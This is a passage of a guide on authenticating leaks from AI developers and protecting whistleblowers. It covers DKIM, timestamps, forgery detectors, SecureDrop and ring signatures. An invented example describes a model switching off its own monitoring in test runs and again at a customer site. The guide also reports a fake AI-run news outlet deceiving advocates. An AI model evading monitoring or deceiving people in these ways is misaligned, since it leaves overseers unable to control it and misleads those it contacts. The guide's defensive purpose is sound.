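DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) is a digital signature that the sending mail server adds to an email on behalf of its domain, the part of the address after the @ sign. Engineers designed it to stop spammers from faking sender addresses and did not intend it for checking leaks. The server signs with a secret private key, and the domain's owner publishes the matching public key, which can check signatures but can't make them.

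Suppose a manager at an invented developer emails an outside contractor: "Cut the test from 60 days to 6." The developer's mail server then does the following:

1. It computes a hash of the body of the email, including any attachments.
2. It chooses which header lines to protect. The sender's address is compulsory, and servers usually add the recipient, the subject and the date.
3. It signs those lines and the body hash together with the private key.
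4. It adds a hidden header containing the signature, the body hash, the domain and a label called a selector, which identifies the key it used.

In short:

signature = Sign(private key, protected headers + hash of the body)

The public key is stored in the Domain Name System (DNS), the public directory that computers use to look up domains. To verify the email, the reader's software uses the domain and selector in the hidden header to fetch the key. It recomputes the hash of the body and compares it with the one in the header, then uses the public key to check whether the signature matches the protected headers and the body hash. The contractor's server runs these checks when the email arrives, and a reporter with the complete message file can run them years later.

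If someone changes "6" to "16", the body hash no longer matches. A forger could put the new hash into the header, but then the signature would fail, and making a new one requires the private key.

A valid signature ties an email to a domain, but it does not show who wrote the email or whether its contents are true. In 2020 the security researcher Robert Graham checked one 2015 email from data that had reportedly been on a laptop belonging to Hunter Biden, whose father, Joe Biden, was vice president when the email was sent. It appeared to come from Vadym Pozharskyi, an adviser to a Ukrainian energy company, and the signature was valid. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2020) explains that the signature linked an account Pozharskyi used to one Hunter Biden used, and showed that nobody had altered the body. Graham cautioned that the email might reflect either a secret meeting with the vice president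 or a handshake at a Washington social function.

### The laptop emails

The Washington Post's *2 experts used email headers to determine veracity* (2022) describes a much larger check. In 2021 the newspaper obtained a portable drive from a conservative political researcher who had once worked for Stephen Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. The drive supposedly held data from the same laptop. Two security experts, Matthew Green of Johns Hopkins University and Jake Williams of the research group IANS, examined the drive independently.

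Together, the experts verified about 22,000 of the nearly 129,000 emails, or 17%, from their cryptographic signatures. The other 107,000 may still be genuine, because many genuine emails have no usable signature, and without one the experts could not tell a genuine email from an invented one. But the verified emails don't show that the rest are genuine, since someone planting a false email would have good reason to hide it among thousands of real ones.

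Neither expert found clear evidence of tampering, but they couldn't rule it out. People had handled the drive over the years in ways that damaged important files, and Williams noted that "several key pieces of evidence useful in discovering tampering were not available". Other copies of the data were also circulating. CBS News, which had a different copy examined, mentioned reports that some later versions seemed to include data added after April 2019. CyberScoop's *Hunter Biden emails that Trump allies shared contain signs of possible ‘tampering’* reports similar doubts about one set of the emails.

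Experts used the signatures to verify 22,000 emails on a drive that nobody could vouch for as a whole. They might have been able to say more about the rest if there had been a proper record of who had held the drive and an untouched first copy. An insider with a dozen files can keep both the record and the copy.

The newspaper also looked for support outside the drive. Swedish government records confirmed emails about office space that Hunter Biden had rented, and bank documents that Senate investigators had acquired confirmed others. Reporters also checked some emails with other people who had received them. These methods work just as well on email without a signature, which includes much of the email inside a company.

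### Where email signatures fall short

Some mail systems sign only outgoing mail, so a message between two colleagues may have no signature that an outsider could check. This may be true of the emails in which two OpenAI employees warned executives about monitoring. Mail to contractors and outside evaluators is more likely to be signed. An insider can look at the headers of any routine internal message to see whether her company's system signs internal mail.

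Forwarding an email also weakens it as evidence, because the forwarded copy is a new email that quotes the old one, and the person forwarding it could have edited the quotation first. The new signature shows only that the forwarder's server sent this version. Attaching the original as a message file preserves its signature, though sending it from a work account to a private one leaves a trail and may break company rules. Harmless changes can also invalidate a signature, such as when a mailing list adds a footer or a security system inserts a warning about outside senders, so a failed check does not prove forgery.

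Redaction is harder still, because the signature usually covers the recipient line, and blacking out the insider's address makes the check fail. If the email went to a staff-wide list, that line may show only the list. Servers also add delivery lines that can identify her, but the signature doesn't normally cover those, so an expert can remove them without breaking it. If the email went to only three people, she has to let someone she trusts check the full message without publishing it.

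Domains replace their keys from time to time, and once the old public key has disappeared from the directory, a reader needs an archived copy to check the email. Graham could check an email from 2015 only because people had kept the public key that Google used until 2016. An insider should save the public key with the email, preferably through a public archive or her lawyer, because she could have made up a key that only she recorded. Private keys can also leak, or be too short to be safe. In 2012 the researcher Zachary Harris showed that Google and several other companies were using keys that an attacker could crack within hours on rented computers.

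In a report about a developer, the accused company or its mail provider holds the private key. The company can therefore remove the public key from the directory, or sign an email today and date it last year. But it has little reason to forge evidence against itself, so a damaging signed email is hard to disown. The company would have to argue that someone hijacked an account, stole the key or abused an administrator's access. All of these happen, and a fair reporter will ask what evidence the company has for its claim. A signed email that clears the company deserves less weight, unless someone outside the company can show that they received it at the time.

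### Should old keys become public?

Green verified emails for the newspaper, but he would prefer that such verification were impossible. He has urged Google to replace its signing keys regularly and publish the old private ones. Anyone could then forge an old email with a valid signature, so the signature would no longer prove that the email was genuine.

He argues that DKIM is needed only until an email arrives, usually within minutes. The lasting proof is a side effect that users never asked for, and it makes stolen mail more valuable to blackmailers, who can show that it is real. *KeyForge*, by Specter, Park and Green, proposed a kind of signature designed to become forgeable after a time. Some administrators already publish their old keys. In *DKIM*, diziet (2023) released a tool that does this automatically, and in *dkim privates* the owner of another domain describes doing it for more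 than three years, with a new key every day.

Critics answer that the accident is useful. News organisations have used the signatures to confirm emails of public importance, and thieves would probably steal mail anyway. The signatures also protect people from invented emails, because a forger can't produce a valid signature. If old keys were public, forgers could add signatures that look right to anyone who doesn't know when each key expired. Green's supporters reply that people who want lasting proof can sign their emails deliberately. That works for a contract, but someone who tells staff to skip a safety test is unlikely to sign the instruction deliberately.

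Green is probably right about private individuals. For an insider at an AI developer, though, losing the ability to verify old signed emails would be serious, because they are among the few pieces of evidence she can show that don't depend on the company's word. A developer would have a respectable reason to publish its old keys, since thieves target it too, but publishing them would also make its old emails easier for it to deny.

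If an insider can prove that she had the signed email before the private key became public, the signature is still good evidence, because outsiders could not have forged it at that time. Green knew of this objection but thought it unimportant, since a hacker who breaks into a mailbox typically takes years of old mail at once. An insider who saves an email the week it arrives is in a better position than the hacker, provided she can prove the date.

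### Fixing a date with a hash

An insider can use a timestamping service to prove that a document existed by a certain date. She computes the document's hash and sends the service only the hash, so the service never sees the document. The service adds the date and time, signs the result and sends it back. Some services also record hashes in a public ledger such as Bitcoin's. Thousands of computers keep copies of that ledger, so nobody has to trust the service itself.

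In an invented case, an engineer receives an internal report on 3 March stating that a model switched off its own monitoring in 4 of 200 test runs. On her lawyer's advice, she timestamps the file that evening. On 20 June the released model does the same thing at a customer's site, and the company says it had no warning. In July a reporter computes the hash of the engineer's file and finds that it matches the hash in the March timestamp.

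The file therefore existed by 3 March, more than three months before the incident became public, so nobody wrote it with hindsight. This is useful because many forgeries are written after the news breaks. As with any hash, the match doesn't prove that the company wrote the report, because the engineer could have invented it on 2 March. A timestamp also shows only that a document existed by a certain date, so it can't show that a memo dated January was written in January.

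A hoaxer could timestamp twenty vague memos about different failures and later show only the one that came true. If each had a 5% chance of coming true, the chance of at least one success would be 64% (1 − 0.95^20). Detailed memos make this much harder, because a hoaxer is far less likely to guess "4 of 200 runs" on a named test server correctly than "problems with monitoring". It also helps to have a lawyer who can confirm that the engineer lodged only one file, or a sealed deposit with a regulator.

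Timestamps carry a less obvious risk for the source. If she publishes the hash of an exact company file, the company can compute the hash of every file on its servers, find the match and look up who opened it. She can prevent this by hashing the file together with a long random string:

published hash = hash(file + random string)

Nobody can reproduce the hash without both the file and the random text. The whistleblower can put them into one archive, hash the archive and never alter it. If she loses the random text, the timestamp becomes useless. For a signed email, the archive should also contain the public key.

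### Why office documents rarely have content credentials

Timestamping works on any file, but someone has to remember to do it. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies, publishes a standard for automatically recording a file's history in records called Content Credentials. A camera that supports the standard attaches a signed statement of when it took a picture, along with a hash of the image. If someone crops the picture in software that supports the standard, the software adds its own signed entry. A reader's software checks that the image matches the latest hash and that the signatures come from trusted makers.

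Most office documents have no such credentials. The standard can cover PDFs, but word processors, wikis and workplace chat programs rarely create credentials for ordinary text. Companies track internal documents through accounts and version histories on their own servers, and have had little reason to give outsiders a way to check them. Much internal writing isn't a separate file until someone exports it. Where credentials do exist, a screenshot doesn't preserve them, and many websites and messaging apps strip them out. The lack of credentials is therefore little reason to suspect that a leaked memo is forged.

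An insider could photograph her screen with a camera that attaches credentials to its pictures. The credentials would be evidence that the camera took the picture on a certain day, but the document on the screen could still be a forgery. They might also identify the camera, and therefore the insider. A mention of AI in the credentials is as ambiguous as the watermark in the supposed Homeland Security memo.

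### How well detectors spot forged documents

Software that looks for traces of AI may be unreliable for checking a document that arrives with no signature, timestamp or credentials. Fu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Natural Images*, tested nine existing detectors on equal numbers of genuine and AI-made document images. Guessing would have scored 50%, and the detectors' average accuracy ranged from 50.6% to 70.2%. A detector that the researchers trained on documents reached 85.3%.

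All the detectors did worst on edited images of born-digital documents, which began as computer files rather than on paper and include most leaked memos. The document-trained detector scored 65.6% on one set of these and exactly 50% on another. One existing detector, built partly to find document forgeries, was right only 8.3% of the time on the first set.

A forger may need to change very little of a document. Zhao, Xia and colleagues (2026) point out in *DocForge-Bench* that 95% to 99.7% of the pixels in a typical forged document are authentic. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested three detectors in *AIForge-Doc* on genuine receipts and forms in which AI had altered a single field. They measured how often each detector rated a random forgery as more suspicious than a random genuine document, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The detectors scored 0.751, 0.563 and 0.509. The first two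 had scored 0.96 and 0.98 on older kinds of forgery.

A detector's score is also hard to interpret. *TextFake* (Zhang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 detectors and three general AI models on fabricated screenshots, documents and news pages. None exceeded 80% accuracy, and routine changes to an image pushed detectors' accuracy towards chance. Dense text made forgeries harder to detect. Fu and colleagues attribute part of this difficulty to the cut-off score above which a detector calls an image fake. To keep false alarms at 5%, one detector needed a cut-off of 0.78 on areas without text but 0.21 on areas full of it. A reporter who sees a score of 0.5 on a website can't know which cut-off applies. *TextRich* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also found that detectors' performance varied widely between types of image, such as tables, receipts and screenshots of software.

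When Fu and colleagues set each detector to flag 5% of genuine photographed documents, the best one caught 59% of the AI-made ones. A genuine document then passes 95% of the time and a fake 41%, so a pass multiplies the odds that a document is genuine by about 2.3. A tip with a 23% chance of being genuine rises to 41%, which isn't nearly enough for a reporter to publish. If the detector flags the document, the chance falls to under 3%. But that assumes the 5% false-alarm rate holds for leaked documents, which sources often crop, compress and redact. If the detector wrongly flagged 30% of genuine leaks, a flagged tip would still have a 13% chance of being genuine.

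General AI models can do better when a forgery contains logical mistakes. In *GPT4o-Receipt*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) showed five models 935 receipts made with OpenAI's image tools and 300 genuine ones. Thirty people rated how realistic the same receipts looked, and the researchers inferred from the ratings which receipts the raters would have called fake.

| Judge | AI-made receipts caught | Genuine receipts wrongly flagged |
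|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.2% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.7% | 2.3% |
| People | 77.0% | 12.0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 53.0% | 5.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 11.4% | 1.7% |
| Grok 4 | 99.9% | 90.3% |

The best models detected forged receipts largely because the arithmetic on them was wrong. A memo about a safety test may contain no arithmetic to check, and newer image generators make fewer mistakes. According to ChannelNews' *AI Can Fake Receipts In Seconds But Can’t Detect Them, Researchers Warn*, people in a later experiment identified fake documents only 50.1% of the time. GPT-Image-2, the model that had made the fakes, classified nearly 85% of them as genuine.

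*Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?* (Vinogradov, 2026) is more reassuring. It found that publicly available image models could imitate the look of an identity document but not the structural features that a forensic examiner checks, so Vinogradov thinks people may overestimate the risk of such forgeries. But an internal memo has no such features for a forger to get wrong. Even a perfect detector of AI writing would be little help, because staff at AI developers also use chatbots to write genuine memos.

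Checking details against one another seems more promising than studying a document's appearance. In *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave three experienced loan reviewers 134 financial PDFs in which AI agents had changed the customer's identity. The reviewers didn't know about the changes. Only 14 of their 132 judgements (10.6%) rested on a real trace of the forgery, and all 14 concerned account or taxpayer numbers that didn't match. Several of their remarks about odd-looking backgrounds or cropped text described features of the genuine statements. The study had only three reviewers and included no genuine files, and some of the researchers work for Scam.ai, which sells forgery detection. Still, a memo contains similar details to compare, such as project names, dates and job titles.

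Genuine files from the same source help even more. *TrustPaper for forged PDF with Issuer Fingerprints* (2026) describes software that learns how an organisation's real PDFs are built and compares a suspect PDF with them. In the test, it flagged all 300 forgeries by the less capable kinds of attacker and none of 60 genuine files. Without genuine files for comparison, it could not distinguish the forgeries from the real PDFs. The organisations were synthetic and each produced its PDFs in one consistent way, whereas staff at a real developer use many programs. The developer's public PDFs may also come from different software than its internal reports. If an insider can lawfully keep one or two routine files, such as a holiday rota, from the same system as the important document, an examiner can compare the document with them.

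## Choosing a channel and proving insider status

An insider with well-kept evidence still has to get it to someone who will take it seriously, without revealing her identity. She can report to the company's own hotline or message a journalist on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. She can also upload files through SecureDrop, software that newsrooms run to receive anonymous submissions, or write to the Guardian through Secure Messaging, a feature of its news app. If she wants someone else to make the approach, she can ask a lawyer or a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers. She can also report to a regulator, for example through the European Commission's online tool.

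| Channel | What it hides | What the recipient can check | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company hotline | Sometimes the source's name | Nearly everything, in the company's own records | The accused company runs it |
| Signal | What the messages say | Whatever the source chooses to show | Someone gets hold of either phone |
| SecureDrop | Name and location, even from the newsroom | The files, and the source's answers to questions | The source makes a mistake, or gives up waiting for a reply |
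| Secure Messaging | That the source has contacted anyone | What the source writes | Spyware on the phone; it can't carry files |
| Intermediary | The name, from everyone else | The intermediary's word | A court order, a hack or a careless identity check |

### The hotline and the phone

In most of the cases that AIWI studied, the insider raised the concern internally first and went outside after that failed. Starting internally makes sense because the company can fix the problem within days. A dated internal report also makes it harder for executives to say later that nobody warned them, if the insider keeps proof that she made it.

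Even if a hotline withholds a whistleblower's name, the details of her report can identify her. If she describes a meeting that four people attended, she must be one of a few suspects. An internal complaint also makes her the obvious suspect if a newspaper later prints something similar, even if a colleague was the source. Before she puts her name to an internal complaint, she should therefore consider whether she might also go outside the company.

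*CoverDrop White Paper* (Hugenroth, Cutler and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with five Guardian reporters and editors about how they deal with sources. All five preferred to meet in person because it builds trust on both sides. They clearly favoured Signal for online contact, mainly because its messages can disappear after a set time and because they trusted the organisation behind it. Signal encrypts messages so that only the people in the conversation can read them, but anyone who unlocks either phone can see that the source and reporter are in touch. Disappearing messages reduce that risk, but they also erase the record of what the source sent and when, so she needs to preserve the originals elsewhere first.

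A whistleblower's first contact with a reporter is often the least secure. *CoverDrop* (2022), the paper that first described the system behind Secure Messaging, drew on workshops with news organisations and concluded that whistleblowers had no secure way to make that contact. They started on an insecure channel and moved to a safer one later, when it could already be too late. If an engineer emails a newspaper from her work laptop, switching to Signal the next day doesn't remove that email from the company's server.

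### One SecureDrop submission

Suppose an engineer wants to send a newspaper a twelve-page test report without telling anyone who she is. SecureDrop's instructions would take her through roughly these steps:

1. She finds a computer that her employer doesn't own and a network with no connection to her work or home, such as the wi-fi in a café she rarely visits. For very sensitive material, SecureDrop's *Before You Submit* suggests paying cash for a new computer and running Tails, an operating system that starts from a USB stick and avoids leaving traces on the disk.
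2. She installs Tor Browser, which makes it hard for anyone watching the network to connect her with the sites she visits. On the newspaper's website she finds its SecureDrop address, which ends in ".onion", and compares it with the entry in the directory that the Freedom of the Press Foundation maintains. If the two differ, she stops.
3. She sets the browser's security level to "Safest", which turns off JavaScript, and opens the address.
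4. The site gives her a random codename. She memorises it and destroys any written copy, because the codename is her only way back in.
5. She uploads the report with a short message. The server encrypts both as they arrive. According to SecureDrop's *How To Submit*, it accepts one file at a time, up to 500 MB, so she would need to combine several files into one archive.
6. She logs out and restarts the browser to clear the session.
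7. A journalist downloads the encrypted report and opens it on a computer with no network connection. The newsroom sees a different codename, which groups all her messages together.
8. Some days later she logs in again with her own codename and reads the journalist's questions.

The Tor Project's *Tor at the Heart* explains that SecureDrop does not record the source's internet address. A court that ordered the newspaper to hand over its records would therefore get little beyond the files and messages. But if the report's metadata includes the engineer's name, the newsroom will receive her name along with the report, even if she uploads it through SecureDrop.

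Someone monitoring a network can see that a person is using Tor, though not what for, and an ordinary computer keeps traces of the installation. The only Tor user on an AI developer's office network in the week before a leak would attract attention.

SecureDrop also burdens the newsroom. At the Guardian, a small technical team handles it and passes messages to and from reporters, who have no direct access. This slows replies, and Hugenroth and colleagues found that reporters often asked sources to move to Signal. A frightened source who checks twice and finds no reply may not check again.

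### Hiding among newspaper readers

The Guardian first deployed Secure Messaging in its news app in April 2025. It is designed to hide a source's first contact with journalists by making every user of the app look like a possible source. Researchers at the University of Cambridge and the Guardian built it on CoverDrop.

Each time a reader leaves the app, the app waits for a random period, typically averaging about ten minutes, and then sends two small encrypted messages. For nearly all readers, both are meaningless dummies. If a reader has written to a journalist, the app sends the real message in place of a dummy. All the messages have the same length, so someone watching the reader's entire internet connection cannot tell real messages from dummies.

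The app encrypts a real message twice, first so that only the journalist can read it and then again for a server in a building the Guardian controls. The server removes the outer layer and throws away the dummies. It collects real messages into a batch, shuffles them, adds new dummies until the batch reaches a fixed size, and then publishes the batch. Each journalist's software downloads every batch and tries to decrypt everything in it, but succeeds only with messages to that journalist. Replies come back in a similar way.

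An employer who takes an engineer's phone also learns little from it. Every copy of the Guardian app stores an encrypted file of the same size, whether or not its owner has used Secure Messaging, so finding the app shows only that she reads the Guardian. A source unlocks her file with three random words. There are about 470 billion possible combinations, and on phones with a suitable security chip each guess takes around a second, so trying them all would take some 14,000 years.

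Spyware that records the screen defeats all these protections, and an attacker who secretly copies the phone's storage on two occasions might notice a change between the copies. The source also has to trust the Guardian not to unmask her. The system carries only text, typically a little over 800 characters per message, so a journalist who wants the test report has to ask her to mail it or send it through SecureDrop.

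Many sources write too little in those 800 characters to be useful. The white paper's examples of poor first messages include "I know about a major corruption story", and the app now prompts people for context. An insider at a developer could say what happened, roughly when, how she knows and what documents exist, and leave out her team and job title until the journalist has replied. The code is public, and Hackaday's *Secure Communication Buried in a News App* (2026) notes that other news organisations could adopt the system.

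### What the documents must prove alone

The less a recipient knows about a source, the more the documents have to prove by themselves, and most internal documents can't prove much. If the engineer's test report reaches the newspaper through SecureDrop with no signed email or timestamp, anyone could have made it, and AI detectors barely help with files of that kind. If the same report comes from someone whose contract the reporter has seen, the reporter already knows that the source could have had access to it.

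An anonymous source can still provide evidence by answering questions well, but the most convincing answers are ones that few people could give, so they also help identify her. Suppose a developer has 3,000 staff. Saying that she works on safety evaluations might narrow the field to 60. Describing what someone said at a particular meeting might narrow it to eight, and mentioning that she joined after January could leave two. She has then nearly identified herself to the reporter, without the added credibility of giving her name.

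Few sources stay completely anonymous to the reporter as an investigation goes on. The Guardian staff explained that if someone makes claims about their employer, the journalist may have to confirm that they work there. Hugenroth and colleagues therefore distinguish anonymity towards the journalist from anonymity towards everyone else. A source who insists on staying anonymous to the journalist may be giving up a lot of credibility for protection she doesn't need, because the main danger to her is usually her employer. She does need that protection if the reporter is careless or if a court could force the reporter to name her.

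### Someone who knows the name

The usual compromise is for one trusted person to learn the source's name and vouch for her to everyone else. Journalists do this when they cite "a current employee". A lawyer can also vouch for her to the newspaper itself, saying that a client works at the company and has seen the report but withholding her name.

A lawyer's statement that a client is an insider is only as reliable as the check behind it. An editor learns far more from "My client has worked on the evaluation team for over a year, and I have compared her contract with bank records of her salary" than from "My client is credible," provided the lawyer has a reputation to lose. Contracts and staff badges are as easy to forge as memos, so the lawyer should look for records from different sources, preferably including some that are older than the dispute. A reporter can reasonably ask what the lawyer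 saw and how the lawyer checked it. Even a careful lawyer can vouch only for the client's position, because the lawyer didn't witness the failed test.

Several nonprofits now help people at AI companies find someone for this role. AIWI refers insiders to a network of experts through its Contact Hub, whose partners include The Signals Network, a whistleblower support organisation. Psst offers tech workers free, confidential legal advice. Its lawyers can suggest whom a worker should speak to, according to Semafor's *Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers to improve AI oversight*. Psst also holds reports in escrow until others raise similar concerns.

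If an intermediary keeps a list of sources' names, a hacker or a court order could expose everyone on it. A journalist, or a nonprofit adviser who is not working under a lawyer, may not be able to offer the confidentiality that a lawyer can. Before giving her name, a source should ask the intermediary who will see it, where it will be kept and what the intermediary would do if the company demanded it.

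### Signing as one of ten

In 2001, *How to Leak a Secret*, by Rivest, Shamir and Tauman, proposed a cryptographic way for a source to prove she is an insider without revealing her name. In their example, a cabinet member wants to tell a journalist about the prime minister's escapades. An ordinary digital signature would convince the journalist but also identify the source. A message sent through an anonymising service would hide the source, but the journalist would have no reason to believe it came from the cabinet. Group signatures, an older method, need a manager who sets up the group and can identify any member who signs, and the prime minister might control that manager.

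Their alternative, the ring signature, proves that one member of a list signed a message without revealing which one. It needs no manager, and the others on the list don't have to agree to it or even know about it. Each person on the list only needs an ordinary pair of keys, one public and one private. Anyone can use a person's public key to turn a number x into another number y, but only the owner of the private key can work back from y to x.

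Suppose an engineer on a ten-person evaluation team wants to sign the statement "We had six days to test the model." Her software does the following:

1. It collects the public keys of all ten members, including hers.
2. It computes a hash of the statement and uses it as the key for a scrambling function, E. If anyone changes the statement, the scrambling changes too.
3. It picks a random starting number, v.
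4. For each of her nine colleagues it picks a random x and uses that colleague's public key to turn it into a y.
5. It works out the one value of her own y that makes a chain of all ten end where it began. The software starts with v, combines it with the first y, scrambles the result, combines that with the second y, and so on. After the tenth, the answer has to be v again.
6. It uses her private key to find the x that produces her y. She is the only member of the team who can do this for her own key.
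7. It publishes the ten public keys, v and the ten x values as the signature.

With ⊕ as the operation that combines two numbers, the condition in step 5 is:

E(y₁₀ ⊕ E(y₉ ⊕ … E(y₁ ⊕ v) …)) = v

To check the signature, a reporter's software turns each x into a y with the matching public key and runs the chain. If it returns to v, someone with one of the ten private keys signed the statement, because nobody else has a practical way to close the ring. All ten x values look equally random, so the reporter can't tell which one the engineer calculated last. From the signature alone, nobody can do better than guess with a one in ten chance of being right, no matter how much computing power they have. The newspaper can print the signature for readers to check, and a judge who orders the reporter to hand it over learns no more from it than those readers do.

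The ring can also be as small as two people. If the engineer has told a reporter who she is, she can sign a statement with a ring of herself and the reporter. The reporter knows that he didn't sign it, so she must have. If someone steals his files, the signature doesn't prove that she signed the statement, because he could have signed it himself, but it does include her public key.

In practice, the keys are a serious obstacle. Many software engineers have public keys that they use for their code, but lawyers and policy staff often don't. The reporter also has to confirm independently that the ten keys belong to ten real members of the team, because a source who supplies the keys could have generated all of them herself. Using this method also puts nine of her colleagues under suspicion without their consent.

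### Proving a company email account

Most employees have no public key, but nearly all have a work email address. Some newer tools use that address in a zero-knowledge proof, which can show that the person who wrote a message controls an email account at the company without revealing anything else.

StealthNote, an app for anonymous posts by employees, uses Google's sign-in system to prove that a poster has an account at a company's domain without revealing who they are (Lisa A., 2025). When someone signs in to an app with a Google account, Google sends back a digitally signed token containing details such as the person's name, email address and company domain. StealthNote arranges for the token to include a hash of the message as well. Showing a reporter the token would prove where the message came from, but would also reveal the employee's name. So a program in the employee's browser checks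 Google's signature, extracts the domain and the hash, and produces a proof that it did both correctly. Anyone can check the proof with Google's public key, while the name and email address stay on the employee's device.

StealthNote hides the author among everyone with an account at the company, which could be thousands of people. But it works only if the company uses Google accounts, and the company's administrators may be able to see which accounts have signed in to outside apps. If they can, and only one employee has ever signed in to StealthNote, they could identify her despite the cryptography.

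In 2025 the Applied Social Media Lab at Harvard built three prototypes with Psst that try to avoid alerting the employer. Trapp, in *Selfhood in the Shadows*, explains how they work:

- The first uses the fact that sites such as LinkedIn and GitHub have often verified a person's work email already. A browser extension records what the site sends and produces a proof that the account has a verified address at the company, while concealing the name and the full address. Former employees can use it too, if they verified the address before they left.
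- The second gives the employee a random grocery list, which she emails from her work account to her personal one. She uploads the email to a server that checks its DKIM signature and the list. Without the list, anyone who had ever received an email from the company could pretend to have sent it. The employer sees only a grocery list. But the signature covers the sender's address, so she has to trust whoever runs the server.
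- The third checks whether the person is connecting from the company's own network, and disguises the connection as a visit to an ordinary website. It suits only large organisations with well-known network addresses, and a visitor on the office wi-fi might pass. The source would also have to do something that SecureDrop warns against, which is to contact a whistleblowing service over her employer's network.

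The code for all three is public, and the grocery-list tool has a live demonstration, according to Applied Social Media Lab's *Identity Verification and Collective Safety with Psst*. Fischietto's *How It Works* describes another prototype, which uses a sign-in token as StealthNote does but attaches it to a whistleblower's report. An insider in 2026 can try several tools, but most are prototypes, and she may have trouble finding a reporter who knows what to do with the result. BitDegree reported that StealthNote's first users in early 2025 came largely from cryptocurrency organisations and universities, and that most posted short greetings or messages of support.

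### What a proof of employment leaves open

Proving that a source works at a company does not verify the document she sends. She may lie because of a grudge, or repeat a rumour that she believes. A company that wanted to embarrass a newspaper could also have a real employee send it a false memo.

Someone else may also be using the account, since a thief with an employee's password or unlocked laptop can produce the same proof the employee could. Contractors and interns may also have addresses at the company's domain. Trapp reports that Psst considers the risk of outsiders posing as insiders fairly low and expects lawyers and journalists to filter out false reports later. That may be right for a legal charity, but a newspaper about to publish a damaging story on a frontier developer is a more attractive target.

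A small group gives little cover. The one in ten chance holds only if the company has no other information, and it usually has some. If managers already think one member of the team is three times as likely to talk as each of the others, they start out 25% confident that she is the source. Signing twice can narrow the list of suspects further. Suppose the engineer signs one statement as a member of her ten-person team and another as one of eight people at a meeting, and only three people belong to both groups. If the company realises that the same person wrote both statements, it has three suspects. A larger group is safer but proves less, because a statement from one of 3,000 employees could come from someone who doesn't work on AI, such as a member of the catering team.

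Anonymous proofs also can't be counted as separate witnesses. Nobody can tell whether two ring signatures came from the same person, so one employee could sign five statements and appear to be five people. A lawyer who has met two sources can at least say they are different people.

Even so, a proof of employment could help a reporter a great deal. In an invented example, a tip that comes with a detailed report has a 23% chance of being genuine, and 30% of genuine sources but only 1% of hoaxers could supply a proof. A proof would raise the chance to 90%, while the lack of one would lower it only to about 17%. But, as with signed recordings, wide use would make the absence of a proof suspicious. If 90% of genuine sources had one, a tip without it would have only a 3% chance of being genuine.

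### Interviewers who don't exist

Sources, like reporters, can be deceived. In February 2026 PauseAI, which campaigns to pause development of the most powerful AI, received an email from "Michael Chen" of a news site called The Wire by Acutus, asking for a response to an article about "escalating anti-AI radicalism", according to PauseAI's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates*. In April he wrote to Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode. That email already included the article's title, its questions were loaded, and the only format offered was a written interview.

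Calvin passed it to Tyler Johnston, who runs The Midas Project, a nonprofit critical of AI companies. In *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, Johnston (2026) concluded that Chen was almost certainly software. Acutus had published 94 articles in under four months with no bylines or named editors. A detector classified 69% of them as entirely AI-generated and another 28% as partly so. The site's code was better evidence, because it contained a button for generating a story draft and a field for questions that an "AI interviewer" should ask. At least one person, a Harvard professor, seems to have been fooled. He wrote on LinkedIn that he had been pleased to share his thoughts with a group of independent journalists.

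The evidence about who paid for the site is much weaker. The president of Novus Public Affairs, a public relations firm, had promoted the site's articles, and some articles favoured the firm's clients. One of those clients is Targeted Victory, a political consultancy whose chief executive co-founded Leading the Future, a super PAC (an American political fund that can raise and spend unlimited sums). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is one of the fund's main donors. Johnston inferred that the super PAC might be using Acutus, but Futurism described the link as "not a smoking gun", and a shared client list does not show who ordered or paid for the articles.

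OpenAI denies any financial link to the fund. OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* states that the company has made no donations to super PACs and regards its employees' political activity as separate. Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports a Leading the Future spokesperson's statement that neither it nor its affiliates had ever received money from OpenAI. By August both had distanced themselves from the site, which had attracted almost no readers and published nothing since Johnston's article, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026).

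Chen's known targets were campaigners and experts, and nothing suggests he was looking for leakers. But anyone running such a system could email every engineer at a developer for almost nothing, and keep up a friendly correspondence with each one who replied. An insider who answered would be giving her account to strangers who might work for anyone, including her employer. She couldn't rely on a promise of confidentiality either. One Acutus article criticised a broadcaster who campaigns on AI safety, and reported that one of his clients had "privately indicated" it no longer worked with him.

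### How a source can check a recipient

Chen would have failed a basic check, since Calvin and Johnston found no reporter by that name connected with the site. A source can look for a named editor and several years of articles under the reporter's name, ideally with corrections and public responses from other people.

A more careful impostor would use a real reporter's name, so she also has to confirm that the messages come from that person. She can type in the newspaper's web address herself, rather than following a link in the email, and use the phone number or Signal details listed there. If the real reporter knows nothing about the earlier messages, they came from an impostor. A phone or video call is harder to fake than a written interview, but AI can now imitate voices and faces, so a call to a number the stranger supplied doesn't prove who is speaking. A meeting at the newspaper's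 office is much better, if she can get there safely.

Some channels help a whistleblower check whom she is contacting. In Secure Messaging, the Guardian certifies its journalists' keys, so a stranger can't simply set up an account in a reporter's name. The app comes with the newspaper's main public key, and the Guardian can print a hash of that key in its paper edition, where a hacker would find it hard to change. With SecureDrop, she compares two copies of the address from different websites. Both methods establish which organisation she has reached, but not how well its reporters protect sources. To judge that, she can ask a lawyer who has dealt with them or look at how they have treated sources in earlier stories.

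A whistleblower should also check any intermediary. A lawyer should be listed in the profession's public register and be willing to say whether the firm has ever worked for the developer. A nonprofit should be able to name its directors, its main funders, and the lawyers who would handle her case. She can ask these questions without giving her name or employer. Until she has the answers, she should not send files or mention anything that only a few colleagues could know.

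## Testing a leaked document in a newsroom

When an internal report from an AI developer reaches a newsroom, a reporter can run six checks to find out whether it is genuine. Reporters used all six long before chatbots existed, but some are much less useful now that documents are easy to forge. The order of the checks also matters more, because a newsroom that starts with the most laborious one could spend a week investigating a prank.

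### Six checks, in order

Suppose a newsroom receives an engineer's twelve-page test report. According to the report, a new model failed a safety test that the company later said the model had passed.

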